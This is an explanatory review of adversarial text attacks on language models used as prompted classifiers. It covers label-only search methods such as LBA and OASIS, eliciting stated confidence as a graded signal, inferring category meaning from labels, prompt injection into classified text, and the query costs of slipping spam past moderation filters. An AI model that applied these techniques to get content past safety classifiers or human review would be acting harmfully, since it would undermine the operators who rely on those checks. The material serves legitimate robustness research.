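# Adversarial text against language models used as prompted classifiers: what label-only access allows and what transfers between model families

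## Language models as text classifiers, and what an attacker can see and change

Text classification means assigning text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate, abusive or acceptable, positive or negative. Developers usually built classifiers by collecting thousands of labelled examples and training a model on them. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can classify text without that training. A developer writes an instruction in ordinary language, attaches the text, and reads the label from the model's reply. A general language model used this way is called a prompted classifier.

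Prompted classifiers make mistakes, and someone who controls the text can search for them. For example, a spammer can create adversarial text by rewording a message until it gets through the filter, without changing its pitch to recipients. How hard this is depends largely on what the spammer can see of the classifier's output and which parts of the input the spammer can write.

### From instruction to label

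In symbols, a prompted classifier is

f(x) = parse(LLM(instruction + x))

Here x is the text, and the plus sign means that the developer's program joins the instruction and the text into one input. LLM(...) is the model's reply, and parse is ordinary code that turns the reply into a label.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, ran such a classifier on SST5, a set of movie-review sentences in five grades of sentiment. Their instruction begins "Determine the label of the given text by selecting from the categories" and then lists very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. Suppose the text is "The cast is charming but the last half hour drags", a review invented for this example. The model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If the reply is "neutral", parse needs to do almost nothing. But because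 the categories are only words in the instruction, the model can also write "mixed", "slightly positive", or a sentence explaining that the review has two sides.

An out-of-set label is an answer that is not among the labels the instruction allowed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model that had to choose among sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise answered "Happy". A conventional trained classifier can't do this, because its final layer has one output per label and the program picks the label with the largest output.

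The classifier's output therefore depends heavily on the parsing step. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, describes a typical example. The code reads the reply as JSON (a standard format for structured data), converts it to lower case, replaces spaces with underscores and looks for a match among sixteen category names. A reply that names no category counts as an error.

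How often that happens varies a lot. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), every model tested added explanations that the instruction had ruled out, even with software to control the format. The share reached 10% for some open models, and all of these replies were counted as errors. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) reports a far lower rate, 100 of 39,172 texts, though for a model fine-tuned on the label set. Most of the labels that model invented were sensible, such as "shipping-issue". A strict parser therefore marks some answers wrong that a person would accept, and if labels are compared literally, an attack that only moves a model from "joy" to "happy" has changed the label.

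Some recent products, such as Jev from the company TypeSafe, are typed decision models, which take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option instead of free text. Their output is always in a valid format, even when the answer is wrong.

### Prompted classifiers in use

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a classification with its reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A traditional safety classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) places the policy in the system message, which is reserved for the developer, and the content in the user message. It also recommends strict output rules, such as a reply of exactly one character, 0 or 1. OpenAI fine-tuned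 these models to follow policies in general, so they are a borderline case under the definition above, but nobody trains them on the particular policy a forum or shop writes. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies in the form of prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers, contains a complete prompted classifier in a few dozen lines of code. The program inserts a user's message between two tags, lists twelve unsafe categories, and asks for a JSON object with a yes-or-no field for a violation and a list of the categories violated. A developer can change the classifier by editing the list, without any training. When the guide adds a definition of "Specialized Advice" that covers financial advice, a comment that it's a great time to buy gold changes from acceptable to a violation. The parsing code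 passes on whatever categories the reply contains without checking them against the twelve. Anthropic estimates that screening a billion short posts a month would cost $3,610 with its small model Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also uses such systems for part of its own enforcement, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models".

Research on attacks is older than these products, and much of it concerns a different kind of model. For years the standard target was BERT, a comparatively small language model from 2018 that developers fine-tune on labelled examples for one task. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, used "large language models" to mean BERT and four similar models, each fine-tuned to judge movie reviews. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in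 *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B guided only by a written instruction. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds, comparing BERT-type models with GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. Readers have to check which kind a given success rate refers to, since the title often doesn't make this clear.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples still often outperform prompted ones. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the original predictors of 24 published papers with Jev. With a prompt and no labelled examples, it matched or beat the paper's own method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's labels. When it fell short, the most common cause was that the human annotators had followed a convention that the label's name does not express. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which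 tested models on sorting attacks by type, found that the gap varied by category. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt scored an F1 of 0.95 (a measure of accuracy on one category, where 1 is perfect), against 0.96 for a fine-tuned BERT-type model. On the leftover category "Unknown", three prompted models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.65. Even a model trained to follow policies often errs when the task is demanding. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists 46.3% for the larger safeguard model and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking on a test that gave credit only for getting every one of several policies right.

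These are errors with no attacker anywhere near, and a fair measure of an attack has to keep them out.

### What counts as adversarial text

Take a text x whose true label is y, and suppose the target model (the classifier the attacker wants to fool) gets it right, so f(x) = y. A changed version x′ is adversarial text if

f(x′) ≠ y, while x′ still deserves the label y.

"Deserves" means that a careful person, applying the same categories, would still choose y. Without that condition, the definition would include edits that change the correct label. For example, a spammer can get a message past the filter by deleting the offer and the link, but the message is then no longer spam. The definition covers untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "approve" on a fraudulent insurance claim.

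Researchers differ widely in how strictly they enforce the second condition. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on typed decision models, makes it a formal constraint on the search. Language models then reviewed the 7,802 finished texts and rejected 2,216 of them (28%). Sultana and colleagues require that the meaning survive and use a language model to score how well it did. For prompted classifiers, Wang and colleagues' formal goal is only that the label change, though a similarity threshold limits the edits. How many of the counted successes would pass a human check is a separate question.

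The first condition has a smaller complication, which is that language models usually generate text with some randomness, so f can return different labels for the same x. Hu and colleagues sent every unchanged request to Jev a second time and found that 0.17% of correct decisions flipped. That rate is low enough to ignore in their study, but it is specific to that model and setup.

### What the attacker sees

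Attacks differ most in the feedback they need.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights ("white-box") | Every internal parameter of the target model | Calculate which words the label depends on most |
| Scores ("soft-label") | A probability or confidence for each label | Keep any edit that lowers the score of the true label, even if the label hasn't changed yet |
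| Label only ("hard-label") | The final label | Test whether a given version works, with no sign of how close a failed one came |
| No queries | Nothing | Build the text against some other model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target model too |

Scores give an attacker more information than labels because they show whether an edit helped even when the label stays the same. If an edit lowers the probability of "spam" from 0.98 to 0.90, an attacker who sees the scores can keep that edit and build on it. With label-only access, both versions come back as "spam", and the attacker can't tell which is better.

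Sultana and colleagues assume an attacker who has label-only access and may not know which model is running. Wang and colleagues also treat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as label-only targets. In Hu and colleagues, the attacker gets probabilities, because a typed decision model is meant to return them.

An attacker's access depends on the deployment as well as the model. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, but a person posting to a forum that runs it may see only whether the post appears. That person does not know the forum's policy and may not know which model it uses. An operator can also reveal more than a label. Anthropic advises developers to use the explanation that the classifier returns to tell users why the system flagged a message and how they might rephrase it. This helps honest users, but it also gives attackers information that label-only access would not provide.

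Operators can also limit the number of attempts. The query budget is the number of times the attacker may submit text to the target model for one original text.

### Control of the text and control of the instruction

The input to a prompted classifier combines an instruction written by the operator, which includes the label list and any definitions, with a text x written by a member of the public. Papers on the robustness of "prompts" do not always make clear whether the attacker is assumed to edit the instruction or x.

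Hu and colleagues distinguish two tiers of access. In the first, the attacker writes part of the content being judged, such as a support ticket, a post, or a note attached to a claim. In the second, the attacker can also change text inside the question, including the descriptions of the options. A spammer has first-tier access. Second-tier access requires an unusual arrangement, such as a marketplace where sellers write the descriptions that the classifier chooses among. Three of the benchmark's twelve attack methods edit the options, so its overall success rate mixes the two tiers, and the rates for individual methods are more useful.

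An attacker who controls only the text can still include a sentence that looks like an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. The operator's instruction doesn't change, but the input now contains text that competes with it. Because the attacker changes only the text, prompt injection belongs with the other text attacks. Sultana and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks on Llama-3-70B to the model treating system and user messages as a single stream of text, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give the system message priority.

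To plant a false answer, an attacker who cannot see the instruction has to guess what question the operator asked and what form the answer takes. Sultana and colleagues give this as one reason to reword the message itself instead, because rewording does not depend on knowing the exact question.

An attacker can also control only part of the text. In one fake-news test, the classifier received a political statement along with the speaker's party, the occasion and a tally of the speaker's past false claims, but the attack could change only the statement.

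### Four measures, worked on one message

Take an invented spam message of ten words: "Your parcel is waiting, pay the small fee here today." A prompted spam filter labels it spam. The attacker replaces "parcel" with "package" and gets spam again, then restores "parcel", replaces "fee" with "charge", and gets spam a third time. With both replacements in place the filter returns "not spam". (The filter's answers are as invented as the message.)

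The perturbation rate is the share of words changed, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Vitorino and colleagues instead report the number of changed words, and count a word with one altered letter as changed. In their tests, an attack called BERTAttack changed about three words per review to fool BERT. Neither measure makes much sense when an attacker rewrites the whole message, because the new words no longer correspond to the old ones.

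The query count is 3, one for each altered version, or 4 with the initial check on the original. This attack would have failed under a query budget of 2 for altered versions. Published averages range from one query to several hundred. Vitorino and colleagues measured 135 for BERTAttack against BERT and 381 for an attack that introduces typing errors. Wang and colleagues report a single query per text, but that excludes the earlier queries on 50 other texts that their method uses to train a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and attacks in place of the target.

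Semantic similarity is meant to show how far the meaning survived. An encoder, itself a language model, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the original message is u = (2, 1, 2) and the altered one is v = (2, 2, 1), the product u · v is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. A different encoder would give a different value for the same two messages. Wang and colleagues use an encoder named T5, while Sultana and colleagues ask a language model for a score from 1 to 10 and accept scores of at least 6 or 7, depending on the model. Their similarity figures can't be compared, and it is disputed whether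 any such number tracks meaning closely enough.

The attack success rate is the share of texts the model first classified correctly that it mislabels after the attack. For the one message it is 1/1, or 100%, which is not very informative. Suppose instead that the spammer has ten messages, the filter catches eight of them unaltered, and the attack gets five of those eight through. The attack success rate is then 5/8, or 62.5%. Vitorino and colleagues use a misclassification rate, the proportion of samples that the model gets wrong. Taken literally, that also includes the two messages the filter missed before the attack, so the same attack scores 7/10, or 70%.

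A success rate also depends on how many candidates the attacker tries per text. Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o on a set of Twitter messages labelled by emotion. They succeeded on 40.8% of the texts with one candidate each, and on 63.7% with five candidates each, counting a success if any of the five worked.

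## Searching for a misclassified text when only the label comes back

One label carries very little information. If a classifier chooses among k labels, a reply is worth at most log2(k) bits. That is 1 bit from a spam filter, 2 bits from a program that sorts news into four topics, and about 2.3 bits from the five sentiment grades of SST5. Usually it is worth less, because the attacker can guess the reply in advance. Suppose one altered message in twenty gets past a spam filter. An average reply then carries

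−(0.05 × log2 0.05 + 0.95 × log2 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits.

An attacker with label-only access has to work from a long run of answers that are nearly all the same.

### Why testing one word at a time fails

An invented film review of 20 words reads, "The plot is thin and the jokes are old, but the two leads are so charming that I left smiling." A classifier labels it positive, and the attacker wants it labelled negative.

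With score access, the attacker deletes each word in turn and checks the probability of "positive". Suppose the full review scores 0.93. Without "charming" it scores 0.71, without "smiling" 0.84, and without "two" still 0.93. After twenty queries, the attacker can rank the words and starts with "charming". TextFooler, a widely used score-based attack, works this way.

With label-only access, the same twenty queries will probably return "positive" twenty times. The attacker then learns that no single deletion changes the label, but not which words matter. *TextDecepter* (2020), an early label-only attack, identified this as the main difficulty.

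Trying synonyms blindly takes too many queries. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, allow each word its 50 nearest synonyms. Eight words in the review carry most of its content (plot, thin, jokes, old, leads, charming, left, smiling). Replacing one of them gives 400 possible versions, and replacing two gives 28 × 50 × 50 = 70,000. If each of the eight can stay or change, there are 51⁸, or about 46 trillion, versions. Dropping synonyms of the wrong part of speech still leaves far too many. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes label-only attack as a combinatorial search in which the number of queries is the central concern.

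An attacker can sometimes get a graded signal by asking the model how confident it is. Without one, most attackers start with a badly damaged text that the classifier already gets wrong, rather than the original.

### Damage first, repair afterwards

Maheshwary and colleagues set out the procedure that most later work follows.

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one after another, and query the target model after each replacement. Stop when the label flips, or give up once 30% of the words have changed.
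2. Put each original word back on its own and check whether the label stays wrong. Rank the restorations that pass by how close they bring the text to the original, and make them in that order until the next one would turn the label right again.
3. Look for better synonyms for the words that are still changed, keeping only versions that the target model gets wrong.

In the example, the attacker might replace six words before the label changes to "negative". Restoring the original words one by one could then leave only "charming" and "smiling" changed. This takes at most 18 queries: six to change the label, six to test restoring each word alone, and up to six to restore the words in order.

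This works because the attacker no longer needs the target model to rank anything. An encoder on the attacker's own computer measures semantic similarity without querying the target. The attacker queries the target only to check whether a version is still misclassified, and the label is enough for that.

For the third step, Maheshwary and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of about 30 altered texts, combines pairs of them by picking each word from one parent or the other, and tries new synonyms in the results, for up to 100 rounds. In a test on long film reviews from IMDB, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90% to 1.1%. The random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring words made most of the reduction, to 6.0%, and the genetic search brought it down to 3.1%. The genetic search also needs many queries, since improving one word can take 51 (the original word and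 then all 50 synonyms).

Later methods kept the random start and tried to make the repair more efficient. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the population with a single text. It represents each word as a vector, makes small random changes to the vectors, converts the result back into words, and moves in directions that raise the similarity to the original. *LeapAttack*, from largely the same group, switches between vectors and words during the search to estimate directions more accurately. *TextHacker* (2022) keeps a table of word importance based on which earlier edits flipped the label.

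*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drops the estimated directions. It tries a few random synonyms for a word, keeps the best one that still fools the target model, and then tests only synonyms close to that one. Each restored word changes how much the others matter, so *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalculates the ranking after every restoration. It also brings back a search direction, but estimates it with the attacker's own encoder.

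If there is no limit on how much of the text may change, better repair does not by itself raise the success rate. Liu and colleagues state in the *SSPAttack* paper that the random start determines the target model's accuracy after the attack, so that accuracy is the same for every method they compare. On short film reviews from the MR dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 85% to 1% with every method. The methods differ in how much of the original text they preserve. SSPAttack's texts had an average similarity to the originals of 73.5%, against 67.1% for TextHoaxer's.

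Success rates become a useful comparison only when there is a limit on how much the attacker may change. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LimeAttack*, set that limit at 10% of the words and allowed 100 queries. They also went back to working outwards from the original text. Instead of deleting one word, they mask several at random, which flips the label more often. They repeat this as many times as the text has words and fit a linear model to the replies:

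g(x) = θ₀ + θ₁I₁ + θ₂I₂ + … + θₙIₙ

Iᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked, so θᵢ estimates how much word i supports the current label. For the 20-word review, 20 queries give a rough version of the ranking that scores would have given. The attacker then replaces words in that order, keeping ten candidate texts at each step.

On BERT, the attack succeeded on 29.2% of MR reviews, a small gain over the 26.5% to 27.0% for four earlier methods. Zhu and colleagues also attacked prompted classifiers, using 100 reviews for each, and report success rates of 25% on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 61% on GPT-3. These rates may include errors the models would have made anyway, because the formula counts every text the model mislabels after the attack, and ChatGPT had mislabelled 8% of the reviews beforehand and GPT-3 18%.

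### LBA: choosing which versions to submit

The methods that start from a damaged text usually choose a replacement for one word and then move on to the next. If they choose a poor replacement for "charming" early, they may never find a combination that depends on a different replacement. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker return to any changed position at any time and uses a scoring rule to choose which versions to query.

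The attack begins with the usual random start and restoration. It then repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and puts in a random synonym, which gives a candidate x′. Before submitting it, the attacker calculates a score called the target function:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

A stands for aggressiveness, an estimate of how likely the change is to produce a wrong label. It comes from the attack's own history. Let f(j) be the number of times that position j was among the changed positions when a version flipped the label. If the candidate changes position j, then

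A(x′) = exp(f(j)) / [exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(n))].

Because the counts are exponents, small leads matter a lot. A position with three more flips than another gets about twenty times its score.

Q stands for quality, which is a weighted sum:

Q = 0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × words restored + 0.15 × grammar + 0.10 × fluency

"Words restored" measures how far the perturbation rate has fallen since the random start. The grammar term is 0 if the candidate has more errors than the current version and 1 otherwise. Fluency depends on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under the small language model GPT-2. The published formula for this term gives less natural wording a higher score, which is presumably a mistake.

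The attacker compares the candidate with the current version x\* using a rule from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too large to list:

α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x\*|x′)] / [π(x\*) × g(x′|x\*)])

The g terms correct for how similar each version is to the original. Changing one word usually moves the similarity by only a few hundredths, which shifts the ratio by only a few percent. The attacker draws a random number between 0 and a preset limit β, and submits the candidate if the number is below α. Suppose the two versions have equal quality and β is 1. If the candidate changes a position with two recorded flips and the current version came from a position with one, the ratio is e, or about 2.7, so α is 1 and the attacker always submits the candidate. If the counts are reversed, α is about 0.37 and the attacker submits it 37% of the time.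 The method saves queries because rejected candidates are never submitted. Occasionally submitting a weak candidate keeps the search from converging too early.

Using the history of flips seems to help. In a test on BERT, 28.8% of the submitted candidates flipped the label, compared with 21.8% when the attacker scored candidates by quality alone.

Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, in proportion to what TextFooler needs with score access. For MR these are 50, 100 and 150 queries, including the random start. Against BERT, LBA changed 14.0%, 12.4% and 12.1% of the words at these budgets, compared with 25.2%, 16.2% and 14.4% for HQA-Attack. At 150 queries the two attacks' similarity scores were practically equal, so on short texts LBA is mostly better at very low budgets. Its advantage lasted on the much longer IMDB reviews, where it changed 3.7% of the words with 1,000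 queries, compared with 8.8% for the best earlier method.

The tests on large language models used only the smallest budget, which is 50 queries for MR and 200 for the longer Yelp reviews.

| Target model | Reviews | Success rate (same for all methods) | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the best earlier method | Similarity for LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | MR | 89.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 0.83 |
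| Llama 2 (7B) | Yelp | 63.1% | 12.9% | 27.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | MR | 71.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | Yelp | 50.7% | 22.3% | 31.4% | 0.77 |

The 71.7% success rate on GPT-4o after 50 queries came with no limit on how much of the text could change. Changing nearly 20% of a 20-word review means replacing about four words, and changing 22% of an average Yelp review means replacing more than thirty. The replacements can also be bad. In one restaurant review aimed at Llama 2, a model from 2023, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". It's also unclear which model was tested as "GPT-4o", since the paper gives its full name as GPT-4o-mini-tts, a text-to-speech model.

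Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label reviews that LBA had altered in its attack on BERT. The volunteers chose the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR reviews. Some of the other labels will reflect ordinary disagreement about short reviews, but a fair number of the texts counted as successes probably had become unclear in sentiment. LBA changed only about 12% of the words in that test, compared with about 20% against GPT-4o.

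### OASIS: running several attacks in a row

If one attack fails on a text, another may succeed. One method might find the important word by masking, while another happens on a combination of words that ranking them individually would miss. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, compared seven label-only attacks on 100 MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and found only partial overlap between the sets of reviews on which the attacks succeeded. Strong attacks tended to succeed on the same reviews, so combining a strong attack with a weaker one can work better than combining two strong ones, if the weaker one succeeds on reviews that the strong ones miss.

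OASIS uses a fixed chain of three attacks: HQA-Attack, VIWHard and then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a surrogate model to identify important words without querying the target. Each attack starts from the original text with what remains of a 1,000-query budget. A result counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and keeps a similarity of at least 0.9. To choose the chain, Chen and colleagues ran candidate chains on those 100 reviews and recorded the success rate and the share of words changed. An evolutionary algorithm generated new candidates from the better chains. From the chains that no other chain beat on both measures, they picked the one with the best balance between the two. Seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains of three, so they could have tested them all.

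They then used the chain unchanged on other datasets and models. One target was Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, both as a prompted classifier and after fine-tuning on the task. Each cell gives the success rate on the prompted version, then on the fine-tuned version.

| Attack | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | Yahoo (question topics) | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS chain | 48.7% / 42.0% | 60.4% / 41.2% | 51.5% / 56.5% | 40.1% / 64.2% |
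| LimeAttack | 47.2% / 22.9% | 53.6% / 15.7% | 49.4% / 22.1% | 38.3% / 16.2% |
| VIWHard | 45.4% / 17.7% | 45.4% / 14.6% | 38.5% / 20.7% | 36.1% / 10.4% |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5% / 37.5% | 19.3% / 40.4% | 18.7% / 55.8% | 16.1% / 61.3% |
| TextHacker | 17.1% / 18.7% | 19.5% / 15.7% | 14.2% / 23.3% | 13.4% / 32.0% |

The chain performed best in every comparison, though often by a small margin. It beat LimeAttack alone by 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points on the prompted model, and HQA-Attack alone by 0.7 to 4.5 points on the fine-tuned model.

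The ranking of the single attacks reverses between the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. LimeAttack and VIWHard, which look for important words first, did well on the prompted version and badly on the fine-tuned one, while HQA-Attack did the opposite. Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and the result comes from only one model. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the best attack on BERT, or on any fine-tuned classifier, is also the best on a prompted one. The chain, which was chosen on BERT, opens with an attack that scores less than 20% on the prompted version of Qwen2.5.

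These success rates are more informative than LBA's because of the limits on how much a text could change. The adversarial texts that the prompted model misclassified had 2.1% to 6.3% of their words changed.

OASIS's reported seven-point advantage over a chain of the three strongest single attacks is weak evidence that the order of attacks matters. Chen and colleagues report that this chain, which starts with HQA-Attack, succeeded on 49.5% of Yahoo texts against the fine-tuned model, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. A chain that begins with HQA-Attack and gives it the full budget should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone, so the two runs must have differed in some way.

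### What labels reveal about a category

Besides testing versions of one text, an attacker can use labels for many different texts to learn what a category means. This helps when the attacker doesn't know the policy a forum enforces.

In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the role of auditors trying to work out what a classifier's labels mean when it returns only "0" or "1" and has no documentation. They take words from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, have a language model write a sentence for each, and sort the sentences by the label the classifier returns. To measure how stable each sentence's label is, they add random noise to the sentence's embedding, turn the result back into text, and look for the largest amount of noise at which at least 70% of the variants keep the label. The most stable and typical sentences represent the category. A language model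 proposes short descriptions of them, and another model checks how many of the sentences imply each description.

Across five classifiers, 92.24% of new sentences generated this way received the intended label. Du and colleagues could therefore produce sentences for a chosen label without necessarily knowing what the label meant. The method's descriptions of the labels were good for emotions ("joy, cheerfulness" for joy) and poor for categories that depend on purpose. It produced "irrationality, trustlessness" for spam and "fulfillment, prerequisites" for attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

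Du and colleagues also tried an undocumented classifier from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The sentences it labelled 0 were mostly critical and those it labelled 1 mostly favourable, so they concluded that it judged sentiment. A comparison with the known classifiers supported this, but only narrowly. Label 0 was closest to "very negative", with a similarity of 0.36, but the spam filter's category for legitimate messages reached 0.31. Label 1 was closest to "very positive", at 0.32, followed by "anger" at 0.28.

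All five known classifiers were trained for one task, so the results may not carry over to prompted classifiers. A spammer would have little use for the descriptions but could use the collection of sentences that reliably pass as a guide to wording. The sentences are harmless in themselves, and a limit on attempts per message would not stop anyone from submitting them.

### What the query counts mean in practice

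A rate limit alone does little to stop an attacker who needs only one message misclassified. Zhu and colleagues mention that Hugging Face's free service typically allows 200 calls a minute. At that rate, LBA's 50 queries for a short review take 15 seconds, and the 1,000 that OASIS allows take five minutes. The difference matters more for a thousand different messages, which take a little over four hours at 50 queries each and about three and a half days at 1,000 each.

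The search costs very little money. At the price Anthropic estimates for screening short posts, a thousand classifications cost less than half a cent, and on a forum the operator pays for them, not the attacker.

The risk of detection is a more serious obstacle. When the only way to query a filter is to post, a thousand queries require a thousand nearly identical posts from accounts that the operator can suspend. Guo and colleagues give this as a reason to work with low query budgets, and Ye and colleagues note that real systems often restrict queries to stop attacks. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this risk by searching on a surrogate model and sending the target only one query per text.

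A spammer may also need far fewer queries than the published budgets suggest. Most of those queries go into repairing a text that already fools the classifier, and a spammer who accepts clumsy wording can skip these repairs. On a 20-word message, one pass of random replacement takes at most six queries before it succeeds or reaches the 30% limit.

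## Getting a graded signal: stated confidence, repeated sampling and returned probabilities

A graded signal is a number that changes as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. It lets the attacker start from the original text and add small edits, instead of starting from a badly damaged text and repairing it. Suppose the attacker can change five words of a review and each has ten synonyms. Since each word can also stay as it is, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible versions. An attacker who can see how much each synonym lowers the score can settle one word before moving on to the next, and needs to test at most 50 versions.

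An attacker who sees only labels can try to get a graded signal by asking the model how confident it is, or by submitting the same text many times and counting how often each label comes back. Some interfaces return the model's actual probabilities.

### Asking for confidence

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, use the model's stated confidence to guide a word-by-word search.

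1. The attacker sends the text and asks for several guesses at the label in one reply. For film reviews and news items the number is 20.
2. A second request repeats the text and the guesses, and asks for a confidence level for each guess: Highest, High, Medium, Low or Lowest.
3. The attacker's program turns the guesses and levels into one number per label.
4. The attacker picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. A replacement stays if it lowers the number for the current label and keeps the semantic similarity to the original at 0.84 or more. The search ends when the label changes.

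The third step uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. Each label c has a total, α_c, which starts at 1. Every guess for that label adds 1, plus 5 points if its level is Highest, 4 for High, 3 for Medium, 2 for Low and 1 for Lowest. (The paper's description of the starting values is ambiguous. This is one reading, and the others give similar numbers.) The estimated probability of label c is the mean of the distribution:

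μ_c = α_c / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_C)

In an invented example, five of six guesses about a review are "positive", with the levels Highest, Highest, High, High and Medium, and one is "negative", with the level Low. The total for "positive" is 1 + 5 + 21 = 27 and the total for "negative" is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the estimated probability of "positive" is 27/31, or 0.87. The attacker then replaces "charming" with "cute". Four guesses are still "positive" (High, High, Medium, Medium) and two are "negative" (Medium, Low). The totals become 19 and 8, and the estimate falls to 19/27, or 0.70. The attacker keeps "cute" because it lowered the estimate, even though the label is still "positive".

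In one of the paper's examples, a review praises a film as a "refreshingly serious look" at its subject. The estimate for "negative" started at 0.13. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised it to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78 and flipped the label. The first replacement removes the clearest word of praise in the sentence, so the edits partly change the review's meaning.

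An attacker can still use the signal after the label flips. Formento and colleagues kept replacing words in this review until the estimate for "negative" reached 0.97. That could matter when an operator sends low-confidence decisions to human reviewers, because a text that gets a wrong label with high confidence would not reach them. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that altered text and jailbreak-style prompts aimed at the stated confidence itself distort it significantly.

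### Calibration, success rates and queries

The attack needs the stated confidence to mean something. Formento and colleagues checked this with the expected calibration error, which sorts a model's answers into ten groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in group m and n is the total number of answers. If a model states 80% confidence on a group of answers and gets 80% of them right, that group adds nothing to the error. The researchers tested two small open models from 2024 on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative), AG News (news items in four topics) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). Llama-3-8B's calibration error was 0.13 on SST-2, 0.14 on AG News and 0.05 on StrategyQA. For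 Mistral-7B it was 0.15, 0.12 and 0.13.

Those errors are fairly small, but a low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful to an attacker. A model that gives 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an attacker choose between two versions of a text. Llama-3-8B comes close to this on StrategyQA, where it had its lowest calibration error and was right 60% of the time. AUROC, which measures how well a number separates two groups (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.97 on SST-2 and 0.66 on StrategyQA.

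A better test is whether the signal improves the search. Formento and colleagues ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the stated confidence, as TextFooler does with true scores, and attacked the highest-ranked words instead of random ones. This raised the success rate from 19.7% to 28.3% against Llama-3-8B on SST-2, and from 38.3% to 49.6% against Mistral-7B on AG News. The ranking would not have helped if the stated confidence were mostly noise. On StrategyQA it made little difference with Llama-3-8B (45.7% and 44.8%), which fits the low AUROC.

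The main comparison, on 500 texts per dataset, was with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, two label-only attacks that start from a damaged text. Each cell gives the success rate.

| Target model | Texts | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
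| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

Stated confidence gave the best result every time, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The success rates are far below SSPAttack's near-total success against BERT, at least partly because successes here had to meet the similarity threshold of 0.84. The successful texts were about as close to the originals as TextHoaxer's. On Llama-3-8B, their average similarity was 0.88 on SST-2, compared with 0.89 for TextHoaxer, and 0.93 on AG News, compared with 0.94.

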